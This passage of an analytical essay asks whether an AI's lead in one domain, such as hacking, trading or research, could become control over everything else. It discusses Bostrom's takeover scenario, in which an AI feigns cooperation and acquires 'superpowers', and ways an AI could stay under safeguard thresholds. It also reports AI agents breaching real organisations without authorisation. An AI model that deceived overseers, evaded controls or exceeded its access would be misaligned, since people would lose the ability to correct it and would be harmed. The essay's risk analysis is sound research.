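Another approach is to test a model's abilities separately and compare the scores. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Definition of AGI*, which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the best-established account of how human mental abilities relate to one another, and gave each a tenth of the total score.

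GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5's scores were uneven in a way that is hard to imagine in a person. It got close to full marks for general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but zero for long-term memory storage, which is the ability to keep learning new things and retain them.

The totals depend on the equal weights, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect. If long-term memory counted for half and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's total would drop from 57% to about 32%. Someone who thinks an adult unable to form new memories could not hold a job might prefer the lower total. The profile is more informative than either total because it shows which abilities are missing. However, the profile is a year old, and developers have since built systems that partly make up for the missing memory.

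### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, tests whether a system can handle tasks it has not practised. Each environment is a simple grid game that people can solve. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then plan how to win.

To score well, a player also has to learn quickly. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and used the number of actions they needed as a baseline. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores each level by dividing the human number of actions by the AI's and squaring the result. A system that finished every level but took ten times as many actions as people on each one would score $(1/10)^2$, or 1%, overall. A very low score can therefore mean either that a system never understood the games or that it understood them far too slowly.

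The best model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 when the test came out. Two later models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and on 24 July ARC Prize reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. One of the clearest gaps in AI's abilities had largely closed in about six months.

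Some of the original gap may have had little to do with learning. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five of the public games, with similar rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from the period when every score on ARC-AGI-3 was below 1%, completed every level of all five. Some of the puzzles are spatial, so the text versions weren't exact copies. Completing a level is also easier than completing it in few moves. Still, the model could evidently discover unfamiliar rules when it didn't also have to interpret a picture made of coloured squares.

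Astra also scored much higher, 99.9%, with a different *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what the model sees and remembers. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness lets the model keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the record of the game when that record gets too long.

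OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and brief notes about them, but had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores use the same approach for every company so that comparisons are fair.

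Astra's results suggest that memory made most of the difference. With the Standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on reasoning effort. With the adapter, they ranged only from 96.7% to 99.9%, and the lowest came with reasoning effort set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people, including TNW's own reporters, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness for both models, the improvement is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

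Astra's score on the Standard harness is better for comparing models, because they all play under the same conditions. Its score with the adapter better reflects how people use the model and is more relevant to danger, because nobody facing a hostile system could make it forget its reasoning between moves.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation and do not show true general intelligence. That seems too dismissive for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize describes the harnesses as differing in what the model remembers, and Astra's score of 62.7% without the adapter was already a record. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even in games the systems solved. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.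 ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

This is good evidence that some of what Astra learned in training carries over to games it has not seen. It is less clear how much those games differed from what it was trained on. Companies could train their models on the public games and on similar ones they made themselves, and Epoch AI notes that outsiders can't tell what would be unusual for a model without knowing what it saw in training. The games also have fixed rules and a definite goal, and nobody in them changes tactics to stop the player. ARC Prize itself says Astra's results don't establish that it is AGI.

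### Good engineers, rejected research

AI research has no fixed rules and often no agreed way to tell when a question is settled. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but the human researchers rejected both of the resulting pieces of research. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave similar results.

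Programming and research judgement are closely related. The same people usually have both, and their work constantly alternates between the two. If skill at programming automatically brought research judgement, one would expect to see it here. But the study covered only two cases, its judges had their own ideas about how to answer the questions, and newer models have come out since. The study is a reason to test judgement separately from engineering skill, but it is too limited to show that AI agents can't do research.

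### Beating a superhuman Go program

A system can have surprising weaknesses even inside the domain where it is superhuman. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang and colleagues trained programs to defeat KataGo, then one of the strongest Go systems. Their programs won more than 97% of games against KataGo when it ran at superhuman settings. The programs did not win by playing Go well, and human amateurs could easily beat them.

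Go players win territory and capture stones by surrounding them. The most effective attack led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then gradually surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save the stones. The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs, and strong human players learned to use it without a computer's help.

KataGo beat the best humans, the attacking program beat KataGo, and amateurs beat the attacking program, so the players can't be put in a simple order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's doubts about ranking minds therefore apply even within a single board game, if the ranking is meant to predict who beats whom.

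Developers and researchers then tried to fix this weakness. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-built positions resembling the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different kind of neural network. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood new attackers trained against it. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same trick with the ring.

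This is mildly encouraging for people who might one day have to resist a more capable machine, because a much weaker player can sometimes win by finding the right flaw. However, Wang and colleagues trained their attacker in a very large number of games against an unchanging copy of KataGo. People in a real conflict might have no copy to practise on, and a machine that detected how it was losing could change its behaviour. It could also use the same method against people, by searching for mistakes they reliably make.

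## Can an advantage in one domain be turned into control over everything else?

A machine that is good at only one thing may not need other skills if it can use that one to get whatever it lacks. For example, someone who is good only at making money can pay lawyers, engineers and bodyguards without learning law, engineering or fighting. This is different from transfer, because making money doesn't make anyone better at law. A machine that is bad at most things could still become powerful through such exchanges, provided that people accept them or can't prevent them.

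### Six superpowers

Bostrom's idea of indirect reach, which he uses to argue that a fast mind could build a better one, applies to skills too. A machine that can only do AI research has social skill within its indirect reach if it can build a system that has social skill. *Superintelligence 8*, a later set of notes from the same reading group as *Superintelligence 5*, lists six "cognitive superpowers" that Bostrom thinks would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control of the world:

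| Superpower | What an AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Winning support and escaping human control |
| Hacking | Stealing money, computers and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Creating weapons and surveillance |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover |

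Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI that breaks into computers better than any single person, but not better than all the world's security engineers with all their tools, doesn't have the hacking superpower.

The strongest argument that an advantage in one domain could be turned into control over everything else is that an AI might need only one of the six superpowers to start with. In Bostrom's scenario, researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself, and it gradually takes over most of that work. Its intelligence then grows very quickly, and it develops the superpowers it still lacks. It makes a long-term plan in secret while appearing cooperative, and acts openly only when opposition no longer matters. It then has what Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology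 and other resources large enough for complete world domination.

The AI's weaknesses matter much less in this scenario than they would in a series of tests. It can choose the easiest route and avoid tasks it does badly until it has a way to do them well. People may also help it gain control, since anyone who owns a profitable AI has a reason to give it more money and authority.

Bostrom also argues that a patient, careful agent with no opponents could take over much of the accessible universe with no more than humanity's present intelligence, or with some sets of skills that are strong in only a few areas. This is a good reason to think narrow skills can achieve a lot when nobody resists, but it doesn't help much in judging whether they would be enough to overcome human resistance.

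### From hacking to everything else

Hacking is a natural first skill for an AI to turn into other advantages, because current AI systems are already good at it. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* suggests that an AI could use hacking to get money, and that with lots of money and only human-level social skill, it could probably get human AI researchers to help it. With their help, it could make itself more intelligent and then acquire the remaining superpowers.

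Stealing money helps an AI only if it can keep the money long enough to spend it. Banks can freeze accounts and reverse transfers, and the owner of stolen computing power can switch off the machine after noticing the theft. The AI therefore has to steal so little that nobody notices, or spend the money before anyone can take it back.

An AI could hire researchers more easily than it might seem, because many people work for clients they have never met, and it could also use a human accomplice. But a large project needs many staff and specialised chips, so more people have a chance to ask who is paying.

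The research may fail even with plenty of money. Leading AI companies already have large budgets and many of the best researchers, so a newcomer would have to progress faster than they do with fewer resources. An AI that is good at hacking might do better to steal a company's best model than to pay people to develop one.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* disputes Bostrom's claim that, if the researchers succeed, the improved AI would gain all the other superpowers. It argues that skill at prediction and planning may help with science, conversation and manipulation, but that each of these takes much more. It is reasonable to expect all six superpowers only if "intelligence" means being able to do essentially everything human minds do. An AI that is superhuman in that sense would have most of the superpowers from the start and would hardly need to convert one into another.

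A reader of the critique replies that an AI could improve several abilities at once, even if no single quantity lies behind them. That seems right, so an advantage in one domain could still be turned into control over others. But this would be slower, because the AI would have to work on each ability separately, and each effort would take time and could fail. The AI would also have to make sure that any successor it built shared its aims, which is the same problem people have with AI.

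The final step is to use all these abilities to overcome people, who may have built other powerful AI systems in the meantime. If the chain has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of working if the earlier ones did, the whole chain has about a 33% chance of working. These numbers are invented, but they show why a story made of plausible steps can be less likely than it sounds.

An AI needs only one of the many possible chains to work, but the chains aren't independent, because they all end with the AI overcoming whoever resists. If that step has only a 20% chance of working, the AI's total chance of success can't be more than 20%, however many ways there are of reaching that step.

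### A catastrophe without world domination

An AI could destroy most of humanity, and itself in the process, without ever dominating anyone. To cover such cases, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, by the AI risk researcher Kaj Sotala (2018), defines a *major strategic advantage* as one that is enough to put human society at risk of a catastrophe. By a catastrophe he means serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths.

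Sotala argues that an AI could reach this level with a few *crucial capabilities*, such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation, even if it were unimpressive at everything else. This is a good reply to people who dismiss the danger because intelligence has many dimensions, since the AI would have to be superhuman only in the relevant ones, and perhaps not even in those. Sotala points out that whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence.

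The level of skill at which a narrow system becomes dangerous depends on the world's defences, so there is no fixed threshold. A system skilled enough at designing viruses to cause a catastrophe in a world without vaccines might be manageable in a world that can produce vaccines within weeks.

Sotala explains that an AI might act before it is sure of winning, because a rival AI could take over first. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of success if it acts now. If it waits five years, its chance would be 60% if no rival had taken over by then, but there is only a 10% chance of that. Waiting gives it a 6% chance overall, so it does better to act now, even though it will probably fail. In one of Sotala's scenarios, many such AIs do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

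People could also hand over control voluntarily. Suppose a company's AI officially only gives advice, but the advice has never been wrong, and no manager wants to risk their job by ignoring it. By following the advice, the managers turn the AI's skill at business into authority, so the AI doesn't have to do this itself.

Sotala's argument makes serious harm more plausible, but not dominance, because he considers a different outcome rather than adding steps that lead to dominance. However, he warns that a catastrophe could weaken institutions and make it harder for people to coordinate, so a later AI might face much less resistance.

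### When a lead in one domain is enough

Suppose a machine is far better than people at one thing and no better at anything else. If the wider contest turns entirely on that one thing, the machine wins. Otherwise it has to exchange its gains for whatever the contest does turn on, and it has to do so before its opponents put a stop to it. They can stop it by leaving the domain, by getting the same tool for themselves, or by finding some other defence. This gives a rough condition for success:

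$$\frac{G}{g} < \min(T_{\text{leave}},\ T_{\text{copy}},\ T_{\text{respond}})$$

Here $G$ is the amount of money or other resources the machine needs to win the wider contest, and $g$ is the amount it gains per day, so $G/g$ is the number of days it needs. The right-hand side is the number of days until opponents can carry out the quickest of their three options.

One commenter on *Superintelligence 8* worries about an AI that can only trade shares but does it so well that it collects trillions of dollars. Another replies that the world would sooner close the stock markets permanently and make people buy shares in person, on paper, than allow this. If the AI needed a trillion dollars and made two billion a day, it would take 500 days. If governments closed the markets after 30 days, it would have 60 billion dollars, only 6% of what it needed.

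The machine would do better if its gains compounded. Starting with a million dollars and doubling its money every ten days, it would reach a trillion in about 200 days. Thirty days before that, it would have only an eighth as much. Its opponents might not recognise the danger until they had little time left, so the condition is harder to judge in advance than it seems from the formula.

Disagreements about national AI programmes are often about whether the leading country could use its lead before others catch up or attack. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if AI improves explosively. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) answers that a system that would be decisive against today's AI may not be decisive against a rival's system that is only slightly behind. It adds that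 a country that expected to lose might respond with sabotage or even missile strikes.

Four tools that beat people at something meet the conditions to very different degrees:

| Tool | Do gains convert? | Can people leave? | Can people copy it? | Can people respond in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Hardly at all | Yes | Yes, cheaply | Yes |
| Chess engine | Hardly at all | Yes | Yes, cheaply | Not during a game |
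| Fast trading programs | Yes, as money | Yes, by halting trading | Yes, at a cost | With automatic safeguards |
| Computer intrusion | Yes, as money, information and control of machines | Only in part | Mostly | Sometimes |

A merchant with the only calculator in town would have a small advantage until the other merchants bought calculators too. A chess engine can win every game, but its opponents lose only the games and can stop playing whenever they like. Trading and computer intrusion need a closer look.

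### The Flash Crash

Some trading programs buy and sell within thousandths of a second and make money, which people will exchange for almost anything. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, found in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) that a large investor had used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program adjusted its selling to recent trading volume, regardless of price.

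Fast trading firms bought many of these contracts and then began selling them to one another. This increased the trading volume, which made the program sell even faster. In one 14-second period, the fast firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Nobody could have understood what was happening and intervened in that time.

An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned and the contract's price began to recover. Some individual shares kept trading at absurd prices for a while. That day, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices more than 60% away from those of moments earlier, and the exchanges and another regulator later cancelled them.

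The exchange could respond in time because it had already decided what to do. *Superintelligence 5* makes a similar point about the shop chain Target. The company reacts slowly when it has to work something out, but its staff can stop a thief at once because it has planned for theft. Planning lets slow people resist a fast machine, as long as they have foreseen the kind of trouble it will cause. The cancelled trades also point to a weakness in money as a route to power, because a bank balance is worth something only while other people choose to honour it.

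The crash is good evidence that speed in a narrow domain can do harm, but it is weak evidence about a deliberate attack, because none of these programs was aimed at taking over the market or getting around the safeguards. A system with access to the rules for halting trading could keep its activity just below the threshold.

### Playing chess without a knight

When a machine first tries to turn one skill into control over everything else, people still have most of the money, land and weapons. Chess provides a measure of how far skill can make up for having less, because the stronger player can start without some of its pieces.

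Small handicaps have not been enough for even the best human players to beat top chess programs. In 2016 the chess program Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest players in the world, and gave him a different small advantage in each, such as an extra pawn. Komodo drew three games and won the other.

A missing knight was too much for it. In 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon started each of six games with an extra knight and beat Komodo 5–1. The chess rating system gives the expected score of a player who is rated $d$ points higher than the opponent as:

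$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Smerdon scored five-sixths of the available points, which corresponds to a lead of about 280 rating points. Without the handicap, he would have been hundreds of points behind. Six games are too few for an exact estimate, but the knight handicap was clearly enough to put the weaker player ahead.

Part of Komodo's problem was that a standard engine is built to expect the best reply from its opponent. When it starts a knight down, it rates every move as losing and has little basis for choosing the moves that would be hardest for a person to answer. The developers of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, have since trained versions for games with missing pieces. These steer toward complicated positions in which people make mistakes. The version that plays without a knight has beaten grandmasters in fast games. The version that plays without its queen, the most powerful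 piece, often beats experienced club players in fast games, though people do better with more time to think.

A machine that is good at exploiting its opponent's weaknesses can make up for a bigger handicap than one that is merely good at chess. But a chess engine with only its king left can't win even against a beginner who makes repeated mistakes, because a king alone can't give checkmate.

Chess also leaves out most of what people could do with their greater resources. Players can't add pieces, ask for help or change the rules halfway through. The game leaves out some of the machine's possible advantages too. Both players see the whole board and take turns, whereas a machine in the real world could hide what it was doing, act many times before anyone replied, and persuade some of its opponents to change sides. Chess is a good reason not to assume that the side with more resources must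 win, but we can't use it to tell how large a handicap the machine would have, because nobody knows how to express a resource such as an army in chess pieces.

### Breaking into simulated networks

Computer intrusion is the best current test of whether an advantage in one domain can be turned into control over other domains. Banks, hospitals and power companies depend on their networks, so an intruder can gain money, information or control of equipment, and the owners can't simply stop using computers.

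The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures this skill on simulated networks called *cyber ranges*. One of them, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps, from a first look at a company's network to full control of it. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

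By May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The rise from three to six could easily be luck, since a model with a constant 45% chance of success would finish three or fewer of ten attempts about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often. But the newer version also finished a second range, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts.

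Both networks were small and weakly defended, and the models started with access to them. Nobody was watching for intruders, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that these two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, without human help. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11. GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated technical fault. A model with a 75% success rate would have only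 about a 3% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs, so GPT-6.2 Astra is probably more reliable than that under these conditions.

Long tasks can produce sudden jumps like this because moderate improvements at each step compound. If a model completes each of 32 steps with a 90% chance and can't recover from a failure, it finishes the task about 3% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes about 72% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to an AI that tries to use hacking to gain other kinds of power, except that its opponents would be trying to lower its chances at every step.

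The conditions in Zero Energy were still much easier than those in a real conflict. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main limits of the test. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The range had automated protection, but no human or AI team responding to the attack. The network was small, had no real users and lacked the cloud services that most organisations rely on. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

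Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. An attacker who can choose among thousands of organisations can target one with weaker defences.

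### Reaching real organisations

AI models have already broken into real networks. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Some of the tests dated back to April, so some breaches may have gone unnoticed for months. If so, responding in time is harder for people than a simulated network can show. But the disclosure does not describe any model going on to gain lasting control of anything.

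AISI had a similar problem two days earlier. Its *Incident Report* says its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and found that agents it was testing had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without authorisation. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. It paused its riskiest tests, tightened control of internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says it could resume most of the paused tests by 1 October. OpenAI's agents also attacked the AI company Hugging Face that July. In these cases people responded only after the agents had acted, and AISI needed about two months to introduce the first set of new controls.

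People can use the same AI tools for defence. *When AI leaves the lab* describes the UK government's work on using the most capable AI models to defend its own systems. In a defensive experiment by AISI, every model tested found weaknesses worth fixing. This removes only part of the attacker's advantage, because defenders have to repair a weakness everywhere it exists, while an attacker needs only one place where they haven't.

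Organisations can only partly leave the domain. Haigh advises them to disconnect services that don't need the internet, take old systems offline if nobody can protect them, and fix weaknesses within hours. A pension office can disconnect some of its machines, but it can't go back to paper overnight. The encryption that protects banks and governments can't be replaced quickly either. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that the US National Security Agency called discoveries by leading AI companies, alongside possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to the systems that protect key information. If AI broke widely used encryption before people could replace it, a narrow advantage in mathematics would give access to a great many other things.

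An attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026 gives some idea of what happens outside tests. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI tools appeared to have enabled it, but IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* warns against treating this as a final forensic finding. Some services were still offline a week later, while benefit and pension payments continued as normal. In other recent attacks that used AI, the NCSC found that the attackers exploited old weaknesses and that AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) expects AI to help hostile groups work faster and on a larger scale, rather than to change what they want.

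All this is strong evidence that AI can do real harm through one skill. In the breaches Anthropic disclosed, the models breached real systems by mistake, so a deliberate attack with the same models could presumably do more. Sotala's threshold of ten million deaths is far beyond the harm in these cases, though a long attack on power or water supplies might come closer.

The evidence that AI outperforms people at intrusion is good but less complete. Without help, the models did work that takes professionals many hours, and Help Net Security puts GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost at $168 per solution of Zero Energy. That is very cheap for skilled work, but it doesn't show how the models compare with the best human teams on the same network.

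None of these cases is evidence that AI could already dominate people. The ranges tested whether a model could get control of a network, and the runs ended there. To dominate, an AI would have to use that control to get money, computers and human help, and keep them after people noticed and began switching machines off. Researchers could test parts of this on a range where defenders restore their systems and cut connections while the model tries to keep what it has gained.

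## How much does better judgement achieve when the world is hard to predict?

An AI trying to keep control of a network after people noticed the takeover would have to predict what the owners, the police and the government would do over the following months. If good judgement makes it possible to predict their actions far ahead, an AI with superhuman judgement could plan around everyone else. But if their actions are mostly unpredictable, the best possible forecast may be hardly better than a sensible guess, and even a large advantage in judgement would help little.

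### Why better measurements buy so little time

A system is *chaotic* if tiny differences in how it starts grow exponentially, so that two nearly identical starts soon lead to quite different results. The weather is the standard example. Suppose errors in a weather forecast grow tenfold every five days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size $E$. If the first measurements are off by $e$, the forecast stays useful for this many days:

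$$T = 5\,\log_{10}\frac{E}{e}$$

Measurements a thousand times more accurate make $e$ a thousand times smaller, which adds only 15 days. Adding a year would require measurements $10^{73}$ times more accurate. The tenfold growth is an invented figure, but real weather forecasts have a limit too, becoming random about 15 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

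Much about a chaotic system is still predictable. We know that next July in London will be warmer than January, even though we can't predict today whether it will rain there on a particular July afternoon. A planner only needs to foresee what the plan depends on, so a good planner will choose a plan that depends on things like the seasons rather than things like the rain.

Political events don't seem to become unpredictable within a few weeks. In a 2015 study described by Hindustan Times, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that *superforecasters*, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, were as reliable at telling which events would happen 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were 60 days ahead. More skilled people could thus forecast about eight months further ahead with the same reliability, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone soon reaches the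 same limit.

### The AI engineer and the AI chief executive

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that the limits of foresight would keep machines from dominating people. They call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits without waiting years, as with designing a bridge, winning a chess game or writing a program to a specification. Making a company as valuable as possible over ten years is a long-term goal, because nobody can be confident that the strategy is good until the company has tried it. They expect AI to surpass people at many short-term tasks, including hacking and software engineering, but to have only a small advantage at the long-term planning needed to take over the world.

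Barak and Edelman reason that extra information-processing helps less the further ahead one has to predict. A sophisticated model easily beats a rule of thumb at predicting tomorrow's weather, but the two do equally badly a month ahead. People will also have AI systems of their own, so the contest that matters is between an AI with long-term goals and people who use AI for short-term work. Barak and Edelman compare this to two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other with AI engineers and advisers but a human chief executive. If nobody can see far ahead, the second firm loses little by leaving strategy to a person.

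As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men on an army entrance test. Doctors averaged 7.4, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees 6.7, and mayors 6.2. They argue that if quick reasoning were the key to leadership, the leaders of companies and countries would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, but those leaders do not.

This evidence is weak because the averages show who gets these jobs, not how much a more able person would achieve in the same job. Who gets them also depends on ambition, experience and connections. The same data slightly support the opposite conclusion, because chief executives' scores rise with company size, from 5.8 in the smallest group to 6.7 in the largest. One reader of the essay also objects to treating engineering and science as short-term work, because good engineers plan years ahead while many chief executives worry mostly about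 the next quarter.

Barak and Edelman have a better argument about training. If a system gets a reward only at the end of a long task, and any step can lead to a dead end, hardly any attempts will reach the reward, leaving the system little to learn from. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move, but a company can't undo the loss of its reputation. Developers have since trained models that complete much longer tasks, including some of many hours, such as AISI's simulated break-ins. Those tasks are still far shorter than a ten-year strategy, and researchers can restart them as often as they like.

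Another reader points out that an AI would need to find only one long-term plan that beats people. This is a fair reply to the claim that unpredictability makes every plan useless. But the AI would also have to recognise the winning plan before using it, and Barak and Edelman define a long-term plan as one that nobody can confidently assess beforehand.

### A prediction about forecasting and persuasion

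In April 2025, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor made the more testable prediction, in *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. According to the full passage, as quoted in a reader's comment on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, the prediction applies particularly to teams of people, and especially to people with simple automated tools.

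Testing the first half requires a way to score forecasts. The usual one is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores $(0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.04$ if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Researchers average the scores over many questions.

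The Brier score also makes it possible to say precisely what a ceiling on judgement would be. Suppose $p$ is the probability that an ideal forecaster would give after making the best use of all the available information, and $f$ is the probability that a real forecaster gives. If the ideal forecaster's probabilities are accurate, the real forecaster's average score will be:

$$p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

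For an event with an 80% chance, the first term is 0.16. A forecaster who says 80% will average a score of 0.16, one who says 100% will average 0.20, and one who says 50% will average 0.25. Better judgement can reduce the second term to zero but can't reduce the first, just as it can't make a fair coin predictable. How far anyone could improve on the best human forecasters depends on how much of their score comes from the second term. Nobody can calculate that share from the results alone, because they show what happened and not what $p$ was.

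### How close people are to the ceiling

Scott Alexander discusses the evidence in his Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*. Daniel Reeves suspects that people are already near the limit of how well they can forecast. He co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen, predicted sports results and film takings only 3% to 6% better than simple statistical models.

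Alexander replies that sport is a poor guide because leagues deliberately keep results uncertain, for example by capping salaries so that no team can buy all the best players. On the study's sports questions, always answering 50% gave a Brier score only 0.04 worse than the markets' score. On the forecasting site Metaculus, where most questions are geopolitical, always answering 50% scores 0.13 worse than the site's professional forecasters. These forecasters have therefore removed about three times as much uncertainty as the markets did in sport.

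Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best people at about 70%. On his rough scale, a perfect forecaster would score 100, professionals score about 35 and the best human team scores perhaps 40 to 50. Two of his analogies imply eventual limits for AI of 56 and 65. He admits these numbers are guesses, but if they are right, a machine could forecast much better than people and still often fail to predict what happens.

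### Bots draw level

Until recently, the best human forecasters were clearly ahead of AI. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions about the probability of events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in training, as Epoch AI notes. In October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 on it, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better), according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026). Some papers had already claimed that AI matched superforecasters, but they had tested models on past events. *AI forecasting in 2026* questions those claims because information about the outcomes may have leaked into the training data or search results.

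Metaculus runs live contests between a team of its professional forecasters and a team of the best AI systems, or "bots". Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where 0 would be a tie:

| Season | Bots' score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
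| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The last result is effectively a tie. If the two teams were equally skilled, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. But four of the ten professionals each did better than every bot.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, which means only that the data don't rule out equal accuracy. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above superforecasters on "market" questions, which come from prediction platforms and often require judgement about one-off events. The institute hadn't collected new superforecaster predictions since 2024, so it had to estimate how well they would have done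 on later questions.

*Not So Fast* disputes the result. It comes from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, but its objections are sensible. The superforecasters in the 2024 sample worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise as news comes in. The company also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and, by its own account, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before one decision in September 2025, superforecasters were 100% sure of a cut, while the market was in the low 90s. They were right, but a forecast of 90% would have scored 0.01 instead of a perfect 0, so one such decision proves very little.

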